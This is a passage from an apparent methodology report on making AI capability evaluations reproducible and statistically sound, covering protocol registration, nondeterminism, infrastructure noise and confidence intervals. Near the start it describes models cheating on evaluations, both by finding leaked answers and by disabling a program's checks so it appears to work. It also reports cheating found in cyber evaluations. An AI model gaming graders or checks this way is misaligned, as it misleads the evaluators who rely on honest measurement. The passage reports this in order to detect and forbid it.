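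The protocol also has to define cheating. NIST's CAISI distinguishes two kinds. In *solution contamination*, a model gets hold of information that reveals the answer, for example by searching the internet for a walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the scoring program, for example by disabling the checks in a program so that it appears to work. The instructions to the model should explicitly forbid such shortcuts. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, and a model that searches the internet has arguably broken no rule if it was never told not to.

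Cheating is common enough that every protocol needs a way to detect it. In July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reading a sample of transcripts may miss rare cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, a reviewer who reads 50 transcripts at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no cheating. Rare cheating can still matter on the hardest tasks, where the estimate depends on a few successes. NIST's CAISI has AI models search all the transcripts, using a marking guide with examples of what to include and exclude for each kind of cheating. NIST reports that people then confirmed every case of successful cheating it published.

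The protocol also needs a rule for scoring partial success. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, has one score that gives partial credit and another that counts only fully completed tasks. Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks of five steps each. Model A completes four steps of every task, so it scores 80% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. Model B finishes four tasks and completes no steps of the other six, so it scores 40% on both. The two scores rank the models in opposite orders, and converting one score into the other requires the results for each task. Partial credit helps show how close a model is to a dangerous ability, whereas a customer who wants finished work needs the completion rate. A report can give both scores if the protocol has specified which one decides the claim.

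### Checking an AI grader

A program can check whether an exploit works, but it cannot judge answers such as a written plan for a laboratory experiment. Evaluators often have another AI model grade these answers using a marking guide. The Network requires them to check the AI's grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

The usual measure, the share of answers on which the AI grader and the experts agree, can hide a serious bias. Suppose an AI grader passes 600 of 1,000 answers, a score of 60%. Experts mark 100 of the 1,000, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's verdicts, and agree with it on 89. Of the other 11, the AI passed nine that the experts failed and failed two that they passed. The AI therefore passed a net seven answers too many in the sample, so the corrected score is 60 − 7 = 53%. With a cut-off of 55%, this correction would change the conclusion. The method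 uses the human sample to correct the bias in the AI's verdicts on the full set. It is the simplest form of *prediction-powered inference*, one of the techniques the Network suggests.

The sample has to include answers from every model in the comparison. If the grader scores long, confident answers too highly, it will inflate the results of the models that write them, and a correction based on one model's answers will be wrong for another. If two experts agree on only 85% of the answers, 89% agreement between the grader and one of them is about as much as anyone could expect, and the marking guide probably needs work. An evaluator who changes the guide after seeing answers should do so on the tuning set, then freeze both the guide and the grader's snapshot. Otherwise, an update to the grader would shift the scores of a model that had not changed.

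### Registering the protocol

Readers cannot tell from a finished report whether the evaluator chose the rules before or after seeing the scores. Medicine had the same problem with clinical trials, and since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients. AI evaluators could do the same by depositing a dated copy of the protocol with an outside body before the reported run.

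Elicitation slightly complicates registration, because nobody knows the best prompt or harness before tuning. Registering in two steps would solve this. Before tuning, the evaluator registers the claim, the cut-off, how the items are divided, the maximum budget, and the rules for cheating, refusals and partial credit. After tuning, but before opening the evaluation set, the evaluator adds the frozen prompt, the harness version and the remaining settings.

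When a protocol contains material that would help an attacker, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash instead of the protocol. The hash is a short code computed from the file. Changing a single character of the file would change the code, so an auditor who later receives the file in confidence can confirm that it is the original.

The main objection to registration is that tests before a release are hurried and things go wrong. A tool may stop working halfway through, or the model may find an unforeseen loophole. Registration therefore has to allow changes, with a record of the date, the reason and, where possible, the score under both the old and new rules. Evaluators also need freedom to follow up surprising results, and they can report that work separately as exploratory. Registration cannot stop someone from testing in secret before registering. If only the developer can run the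 model, an auditor should also see the developer's records of requests, which would show when testing began.

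## Repeating the run in the same laboratory and in another

A registered protocol fixes the settings of a test, but the score can still change from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three coding models in two harnesses, running each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Although they changed nothing between runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The benchmark's known flaws can't explain this difference, because they were the same in every run. A team that tests once, as most do, could publish any score between the best and the worst.

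Some of the variation is deliberate, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated their experiment at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and the same prompt should therefore produce the same text every time. The scores varied at least as much as before.

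### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store the numbers inside a language model with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

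Outputs vary mainly because of batching, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines. A server processes requests from many users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. To keep the graphics processor (GPU) fully occupied, the software divides the additions differently for small and large batches. In a small batch, it might split four numbers between two cores and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a larger one, it might give all four to one core, which adds them from left to right. The last digits of one user's result therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A common explanation, which Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave in roughly this form in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, is that the GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found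 that explanation incomplete. It repeated one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times with the same data and got exactly the same result each time.

These differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model chose "know" over "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" over "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, and from then on the two runs were continuing different texts. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *LLM-42* by sending 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time and then again in mixed batches. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

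Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This difference is harmless, but an equally small difference in an agent's first command could lead it to a different solution.

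The company then replaced the operations that depended on batch size with *batch-invariant* ones, which add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the time to process 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 55 seconds, and improving one operation reduced it to 42.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have since adopted the method, and other researchers have worked on its cost. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's output fell by 56% when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. Their alternative generates text the fast way, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size, and returns to the last matching token if the two versions disagree. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, kept most of the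 fast operations and padded batches to a constant size while the model generated its answers. This processed 15% to 324% more text in the same time than the batch-invariant method. Their guarantee holds only for the same hardware, software, number format and division of work among processors, so a second laboratory with different GPUs could still get different answers.

Yuan and colleagues tested how hardware changes affect results by running models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. This is fewer than three questions, because the exam has only 30. On a 500-question mathematics test, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, which take up twice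 the memory, the variation disappeared on AIME and fell to 0.12 points on the larger test.

Exact repetition is useful for finding bugs and for audits. If an auditor reruns an openly available model on the same equipment and gets different text, something in the set-up has changed. But exact repetition does not make a score more accurate, because it reproduces any luck in the first run. Temperature zero can also change the ability the evaluator is measuring. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature in one harness, but only 20.4% at zero. Evaluators should normally test at the temperature people will use and repeat the test to measure the variation. They have little choice when the model runs on a company's servers, because they can't control the batches and so can't ensure exact repetition.

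### Failures outside the model

Agents add other sources of variation because they work inside a computer environment that can fail. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of system errors mostly unrelated to the model.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated the recommendation as a strict limit and shut down a task's container (the isolated software environment in which the agent works) as soon as it went over. The leaderboard's system tolerated short peaks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that followed, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six resource levels. Three of the levels show the pattern:

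| Resource limit | System errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| the recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| three times that amount | 2.1% | no significant change |
| no limit | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly rescued attempts that were going to fail anyway. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard data-science tools, and under a strict limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit, so the memory setting can affect which model scores higher.

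The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Other Anthropic models showed the same pattern to varying degrees, but the company has not rigorously tested its competitors' models.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource levels for each task: the amount guaranteed to the agent and a higher ceiling at which the system stops it. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief peaks in use but narrow enough that scores at the two levels agree within the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. This is a good rule for a standard because every benchmark can calibrate its own ceiling.

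The effect of a time limit is harder to control. Anthropic staff noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when its servers are busy, though they did not measure this formally. An agent with one hour can take fewer steps if each response is slow. Developers can reserve hardware for their own tests, but outside evaluators usually can't, so a limit in hours may put them at a disadvantage. A limit on tokens or turns would avoid most of this problem. When the time limit is part of the claim, evaluators should spread the runs over several days and times of day.

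Some tasks may not run at all. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties. Suppose a model solves 70% of those 477. Its score on the full set would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% if it solved them all. Evaluators should therefore report how many trials are missing and why. They should also use the error records to decide which trials to rerun, without looking at the effect on the score.

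### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An average score can hide how an agent's successes are distributed. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (*pass@5*), but only 15.5% all five times (*pass^5*). The difference, 37.4%, is the share of tasks it solved on some attempts but not others.

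Evaluators cannot work out these figures from the average success rate. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the model would solve about 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% every time. The real figures are much closer together because tasks differ in difficulty, and the model solves some nearly every time and others never. To report either measure, an evaluator has to repeat each task and keep the result of each attempt.

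Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of trials as a setting that evaluators weigh against cost. The comment's reason is practical. Two agents may both succeed 70% of the time, but one always fails the same 30% of tasks, so a customer can learn to give those tasks to a person. The other fails on different tasks each time, so somebody has to check everything it does. Princeton's position is stronger for agents that act without supervision, since a single run cannot distinguish between these two agents.

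### Whether consistency rises with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks: 165 from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and file handling, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The twelve measures fall into four groups:

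| Property | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | how much accuracy falls after tool failures, changes in data format or rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
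| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

For the consistency of outcomes, they calculated the success rate p for each task and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five attempts give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three in five give 0.04.

Outcome consistency was low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between attempts. The formula may also contribute, because a model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score. When a model improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. A low score can therefore be a sign of progress, and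 readers should look at accuracy and consistency together.

The number of attempts affects the measure too. An agent with exactly a 50% chance of solving a task should score 0, but with only five attempts it scores 0.2 on average, because chance often produces four or five matching results. A standard that adopts this measure would have to fix the number of attempts or correct for it.

Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over the 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing the tasks they got right from those they got wrong.

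The study supports only the limited conclusion that higher accuracy does not guarantee more consistent results. It covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and 26 tasks is a small sample. Other harnesses might produce different patterns. Four readers also found a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so figures from that version are not comparable with the current ones. They could find it because the researchers had published their method.

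### Four grades of repetition

If a report says only that a team "reproduced" a result, readers can't tell how demanding the check was. A standard could define four grades of reproduction, each adding sources of disagreement.

| Grade | Who repeats the test | New sources of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same team on the same machine, straight away | random choice of tokens, batching |
| 2 | the same team, weeks later | server load, changed websites, updates by the provider |
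| 3 | another team with the same code | hardware, resource limits, local settings |
| 4 | another team with only the written description | gaps in the description, errors in the original code |

Grade 1 corresponds to what metrologists call repeatability, and grades 3 and 4 to what they call reproducibility. Only grade 4 is likely to expose a bug in the original code, because a second team using that code would get the same wrong score.

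Suppose a team's five runs average 62%, and the team gets 61% when it repeats the test three weeks later. A second team runs the same code and gets 55%. It finds in its logs that the system stopped many trials at a memory limit, and with a higher limit it also gets 61%. A third team writes its own code from the published description and gets 48%. When the transcripts are compared, it turns out that the first team's harness let the agent resubmit a rejected answer, which the description did not mention. If the third team had been the only one to repeat the test, nobody could have told whether the gap came from the description, the hardware or chance.

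Every published score should meet at least grade 1, because it needs no one outside the team. When a result determines whether a developer must add safeguards, a team independent of the developer should repeat it at grade 3. Grade 4 takes the most work and is best done once for each new protocol, before many evaluators rely on it.

The main objection to using a second laboratory is that it roughly doubles the cost. The second laboratory could instead rerun a random quarter of the tasks, which would reveal a badly configured system but not a score difference of two or three points. The need to keep test material secret is another obstacle, and for dangerous subjects the second team would need the same clearance as the first.

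### What second laboratories have found

There are few planned comparisons between laboratories, so most of the evidence comes from scores that different organisations happened to publish. Anthropic reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the testing company Artificial Analysis got 60% in its own run. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in some of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in three, even with identical set-ups, so it is no evidence that either organisation made a mistake. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until the set-ups are documented and match.

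Agreement between two published scores is also weak evidence. One laboratory may have used a smaller token budget but a better harness, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

Joint tests are more informative because the participants can agree on the protocol first and then change one condition at a time. Government institutes have run such exercises since November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta publishes that model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so every laboratory can test the same model. A standard should make joint exercises routine and include agents, which are harder to test and have less written guidance. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes agent tests and refers evaluators to other work, including that of Rabanser and colleagues.

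Laboratories comparing results should each run the test several times. If two laboratories run it once each and their scores differ by 4 points, they can't tell whether the gap comes from a difference between the laboratories or from ordinary variation between runs. If each runs it five times and their averages still differ by 4 points, while each laboratory's own runs vary by only 1 or 2, a difference in set-up is the likely cause.

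### Records to keep

The laboratories need detailed records to find that cause. The Network asks evaluators to keep complete logs and to record the model version, provider, settings and code commit (the identifier of the exact version of the code). The experiments on hardware and memory show that evaluators should also record a few more items.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| model snapshot, provider, and date and time of each trial | checking whether the model or the service changed |
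| code commit and saved container image | running the same harness with the same supporting software |
| hardware, memory floor and ceiling, time limits | matching the conditions in another laboratory |
| full transcript and final state of the environment | scoring the trial again |
| AI grader's snapshot and logs | separating a change in marking from a change in performance |
| purpose of each run: debugging, tuning or final | checking that the evaluator did not simply report the best run |
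| errors, reruns and missing trials | recalculating the score under another rule |

The same code may behave differently with a newer version of a program it depends on. Evaluators should therefore save the container image itself, along with the code commit and the instructions for building the image.

Evaluators also need both the transcript and the final state. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer "Your flight has been booked". The transcript records those words, but only the airline's database shows whether a reservation exists.

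### After a model is withdrawn

Developers eventually withdraw old models from their services. If they never published the weights, outsiders can no longer run a new trial at any of the four grades, however good the records are. They can't find out whether a larger budget would have raised the score, whether a better prompt would have avoided a refusal, or how the model would have done on new items.

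Researchers can still re-examine old trials if the evaluator kept the records. They can regrade the saved answers against a corrected answer key, count cheating attempts under a different rule, or recalculate the uncertainty. For example, METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol all came from one set of attempts. But a gap in the records may be permanent. Many developers do not show customers a model's full reasoning, so an outside evaluator's transcripts may never have contained it.

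Openly published models are easier to preserve because anyone can store the weights. Evaluators still need compatible hardware and software, and copies of any websites or services the agent used.

For models with unpublished weights, a standard could require developers to keep each evaluated snapshot for a fixed period, such as five years, and to run it for an authorised auditor on request. Storing a model costs much less than running it continuously, and a developer could load it only for an audit, which weakens a possible objection that old models take up expensive hardware. Developers might also object that stored weights are a target for thieves. This risk is greatest for the most dangerous models, whose results an auditor is also most likely to need to check. Limiting the requirement to models whose test results decided a safety threshold is therefore reasonable.

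## Computing the uncertainty of a result

Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 items correctly, a score of 60%. It would probably have scored slightly differently on 200 other items of the same kind, or on a second run through the same ones. The standard error estimates the typical size of such differences. For independent items marked right or wrong, the formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

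where p is the score and n the number of items. Here that gives √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 53% to 67%. The 95% describes the method: over many evaluations, about 95 in 100 intervals computed this way should contain the true value.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of items with every score. If items can earn partial credit, the evaluator should calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √n. The formula for items scored only right or wrong tends to overstate the error here. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models mistakenly used it for partial-credit scores.

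### Accuracy on these items, or on items like them

The "true value" of a score can mean two things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed items in the benchmark and *generalized accuracy* as performance on all potential items similar to them. A company checking whether a model can handle its own 200 standard requests needs benchmark accuracy. An evaluator using 200 chemistry questions to make a claim about skill in chemistry needs generalized accuracy, because those questions are only a sample of what a chemist might ask.

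The two have different standard errors because scores vary for two reasons. A model finds some items easier than others, which produces *between-item variance*. It may also solve the same item on one attempt and fail on the next, which produces *within-item variance*. If the evaluator makes K attempts at each of n items, the variance of the score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

variance = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

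and the standard error is its square root. For benchmark accuracy the between-item term disappears, because the evaluator has not sampled the items from anything larger.

If the between-item variance in the example is 0.15 and the within-item variance is 0.09, their sum is 0.24, which is the value of 0.6 × 0.4 in the first formula.

| Attempts per item (K) | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
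|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| unlimited | 2.7 | 0 |

Ten attempts per item cut the error for benchmark accuracy by two thirds, but the error for generalized accuracy falls only from 3.5 to 2.8 points, and more attempts per item cannot bring it below 2.7. Adding items reduces this error more effectively. With 400 attempts in total, trying 400 items once each gives a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 3.1 for trying 200 items twice each.

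A common mistake is to pool ten attempts at each of 200 items as if they were 2,000 separate items. This gives a standard error of 1.1 points, which is too small for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mistake with 16 models on 99 programming problems, using two prompts and five runs for each. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for generalized accuracy and twice the correct width for benchmark accuracy. With correct intervals for generalized accuracy, they could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking.

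They also calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model, because about 80% of the problems were either solved on all five runs or failed on all five. These figures apply to one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature, or more problems of medium difficulty, would leave more variation for repeated runs to average out.

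An evaluator needs at least two attempts per item to separate within-item from between-item variance. For an item with K attempts, of which a share r succeed, the variance estimate is r(1 − r) × K/(K − 1). An item solved once in five attempts gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 5/4 = 0.20. The average over all items estimates the within-item variance. Subtracting 1/K of that average from the variance of the items' success shares gives an estimate of the between-item variance. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs to estimate both variances.

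Lowering the temperature may not reduce the error, as Miller shows. In his example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. For tests that the model answers without written reasoning, Miller suggests scoring each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes the within-item variance and leaves the between-item variance unchanged, so the total in the example falls to 1/12.

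### Analysing all the models together

The formulas above use one AI system's results at a time. A *generalised linear mixed model* is a statistical model that can analyse many systems' results together. Like item response theory, it typically gives each system an ability and each item a difficulty. It is called "mixed" because the analyst usually estimates a separate ability for each system but assumes that the item difficulties come from a common distribution, such as a bell curve. Generalized accuracy is then the success rate that the fitted model predicts for new items from that distribution.

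Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. All of them gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple formula gave the widest intervals, a method that used the repeated trials gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a report that one model outperformed another on GPQA-Diamond has to specify which accuracy was compared.

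Mixed models also estimate how much results vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question, which helps an evaluator decide whether to add questions or attempts. Some of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one that asks whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task, so adding questions would be the better way to improve precision there. Models were less consistent on each question in the logic task, so repeated attempts would help more there than on the table task.

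The extra precision depends on assumptions that may be wrong. A bell curve would describe the difficulties badly if a benchmark contained only very easy and very hard items. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, which may also reveal problems with the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the estimated difficulty for the AI models had little relation to the difficulty the question writers assigned. A standard should still require an interval from the simpler method, which more readers can check, and allow a mixed model beside it if the evaluator publishes the code and the result for each item.

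### Items that come in groups

Benchmark items often share a source, such as a passage of text or a software project. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get all five questions about it wrong, and those five failures are not five independent pieces of evidence. A *clustered standard error* allows for this by adding the extent to which scores in the same group rise and fall together. Miller compared it with the ordinary formula on Anthropic models:

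| Benchmark | What the items share | Ordinary error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | one mathematics question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | a passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Grouping widens the interval only for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so similarities among them do not affect the interval.

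A quick estimate uses the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if results in the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if all items in a group always give the same result. For 200 items in 20 groups of ten, with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the standard error nearly doubles, from 3.5 to 6.7 points, and the 200 items provide about as much information as 54 independent ones.

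*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests how a score's uncertainty depends on the number of sources its problems come from. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into a template with many variants, and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored a small Qwen model on each set. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the target score only 51% of the time. The effect is weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project have less in common. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

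Clustered methods need many groups because they estimate how much groups differ by comparing them. When Qiu resampled whole groups to build nominal 95% intervals, the intervals contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. The alternative is to estimate ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark and widen the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the grouped GSM-Symbolic sets. It did not work for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage with ten templates was only 76%.

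Items may also depend on each other even when no label groups them. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this among Open LLM Leaderboard items, using results from more than 4,000 models. An interval that assumes independence is therefore probably too narrow even on some benchmarks with no obvious groups.

### Small samples

The interval "score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few results, the approximation can be poor. If a model solves ten out of ten tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though ten successes don't prove that the model never fails.

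In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true success rates and checked how often different types of interval contained those rates. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. If a model succeeds in all ten of ten attempts, every resample also contains ten successes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

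Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for right-or-wrong items. The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the error calculated at that true rate rather than at the observed score. Its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For ten successes in ten attempts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. The alternative, a Bayesian interval, starts from the assumption that every success rate is equally likely. S successes in n attempts then give a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Critics object that the starting assumption is arbitrary, but the resulting interval is usually close to the Wilson interval, and standard software computes both in a line or two. The older Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage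 but tends to be wider than necessary.

Miller considers the central limit theorem adequate for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree for benchmarks with thousands of items. Since the Wilson interval performs no worse on large samples, a standard can require it for all right-or-wrong scores on independent items, with no need to set a minimum number of items for using the central limit theorem. Small samples with grouped items are harder to handle, and in the simulations only a Bayesian model that included the groups achieved the right coverage across all sample sizes.

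A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how wide these intervals can be. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported 6 completions in 10 attempts by a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from later in its training.

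| Version | Completed | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The completion rate doubled, but the counts alone do not establish that the model improved. If nine successes fell at random among two sets of ten attempts, they would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. Detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% with 80% probability would take about 40 attempts with each checkpoint. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", that the earlier one failed to complete, which is further evidence of improvement.

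All ten attempts were at the same network, so the intervals are for accuracy on a benchmark with one item. They don't show how often either checkpoint would take over a different network.

AISI also plots how many steps each model completed and shades the area between its best and worst runs. This shaded range is not a confidence interval. It tends to widen with more runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows. AISI ran some models five times at the largest budget and others ten times, so the widths of their ranges are not directly comparable.

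### When every attempt fails

A safety evaluation often ends with no successes at all. The evaluator then needs the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures. If the true rate is q, the probability of n independent failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 20 of its attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 14%. A result of 0 out of 20 is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in eight. For larger samples with no successes, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, so it takes about 300 straight failures to show that the success rate is below 1%.

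| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator should therefore start with the number of attempts the attacker in the claim could make, work out the highest tolerable success rate per attempt, and calculate how many failed attacks would show that the actual rate is lower.

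The bound applies only to what the evaluator sampled. Three hundred failures on one network show that the model rarely succeeds on that network with that harness and budget. Testing 300 different networks once each would support a statement about networks of that kind, but few evaluators have that many.

### Choosing the number of items and attempts

An evaluator with rough estimates of the two variances, from a pilot or from earlier models, can calculate the size of the test before paying for it. For a 95% interval of plus or minus h around an estimate of generalized accuracy, the number of items is

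n = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) × (1.96 / h)²

With variances of 0.15 and 0.09, an interval of plus or minus 5 points takes 369 items at one attempt each. More attempts per item would reduce the number of items, which helps if good items are expensive to write. In this example, each new item costs $200 to write and check, and each attempt costs $10:

| Attempts per item | Items needed | Total cost |
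|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | $77,490 |
| 3 | 277 | $63,710 |
| 5 | 259 | $64,750 |
| 10 | 245 | $73,500 |

Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the cheapest number of attempts:

K = √((within-item variance × cost per item) / (between-item variance × cost per attempt))

Here that is √12, or about 3.5. The evaluator does not need to hit the optimum, since three attempts and five cost nearly the same. If the items already exist and cost nothing, it is best to try each available item once before repeating any.

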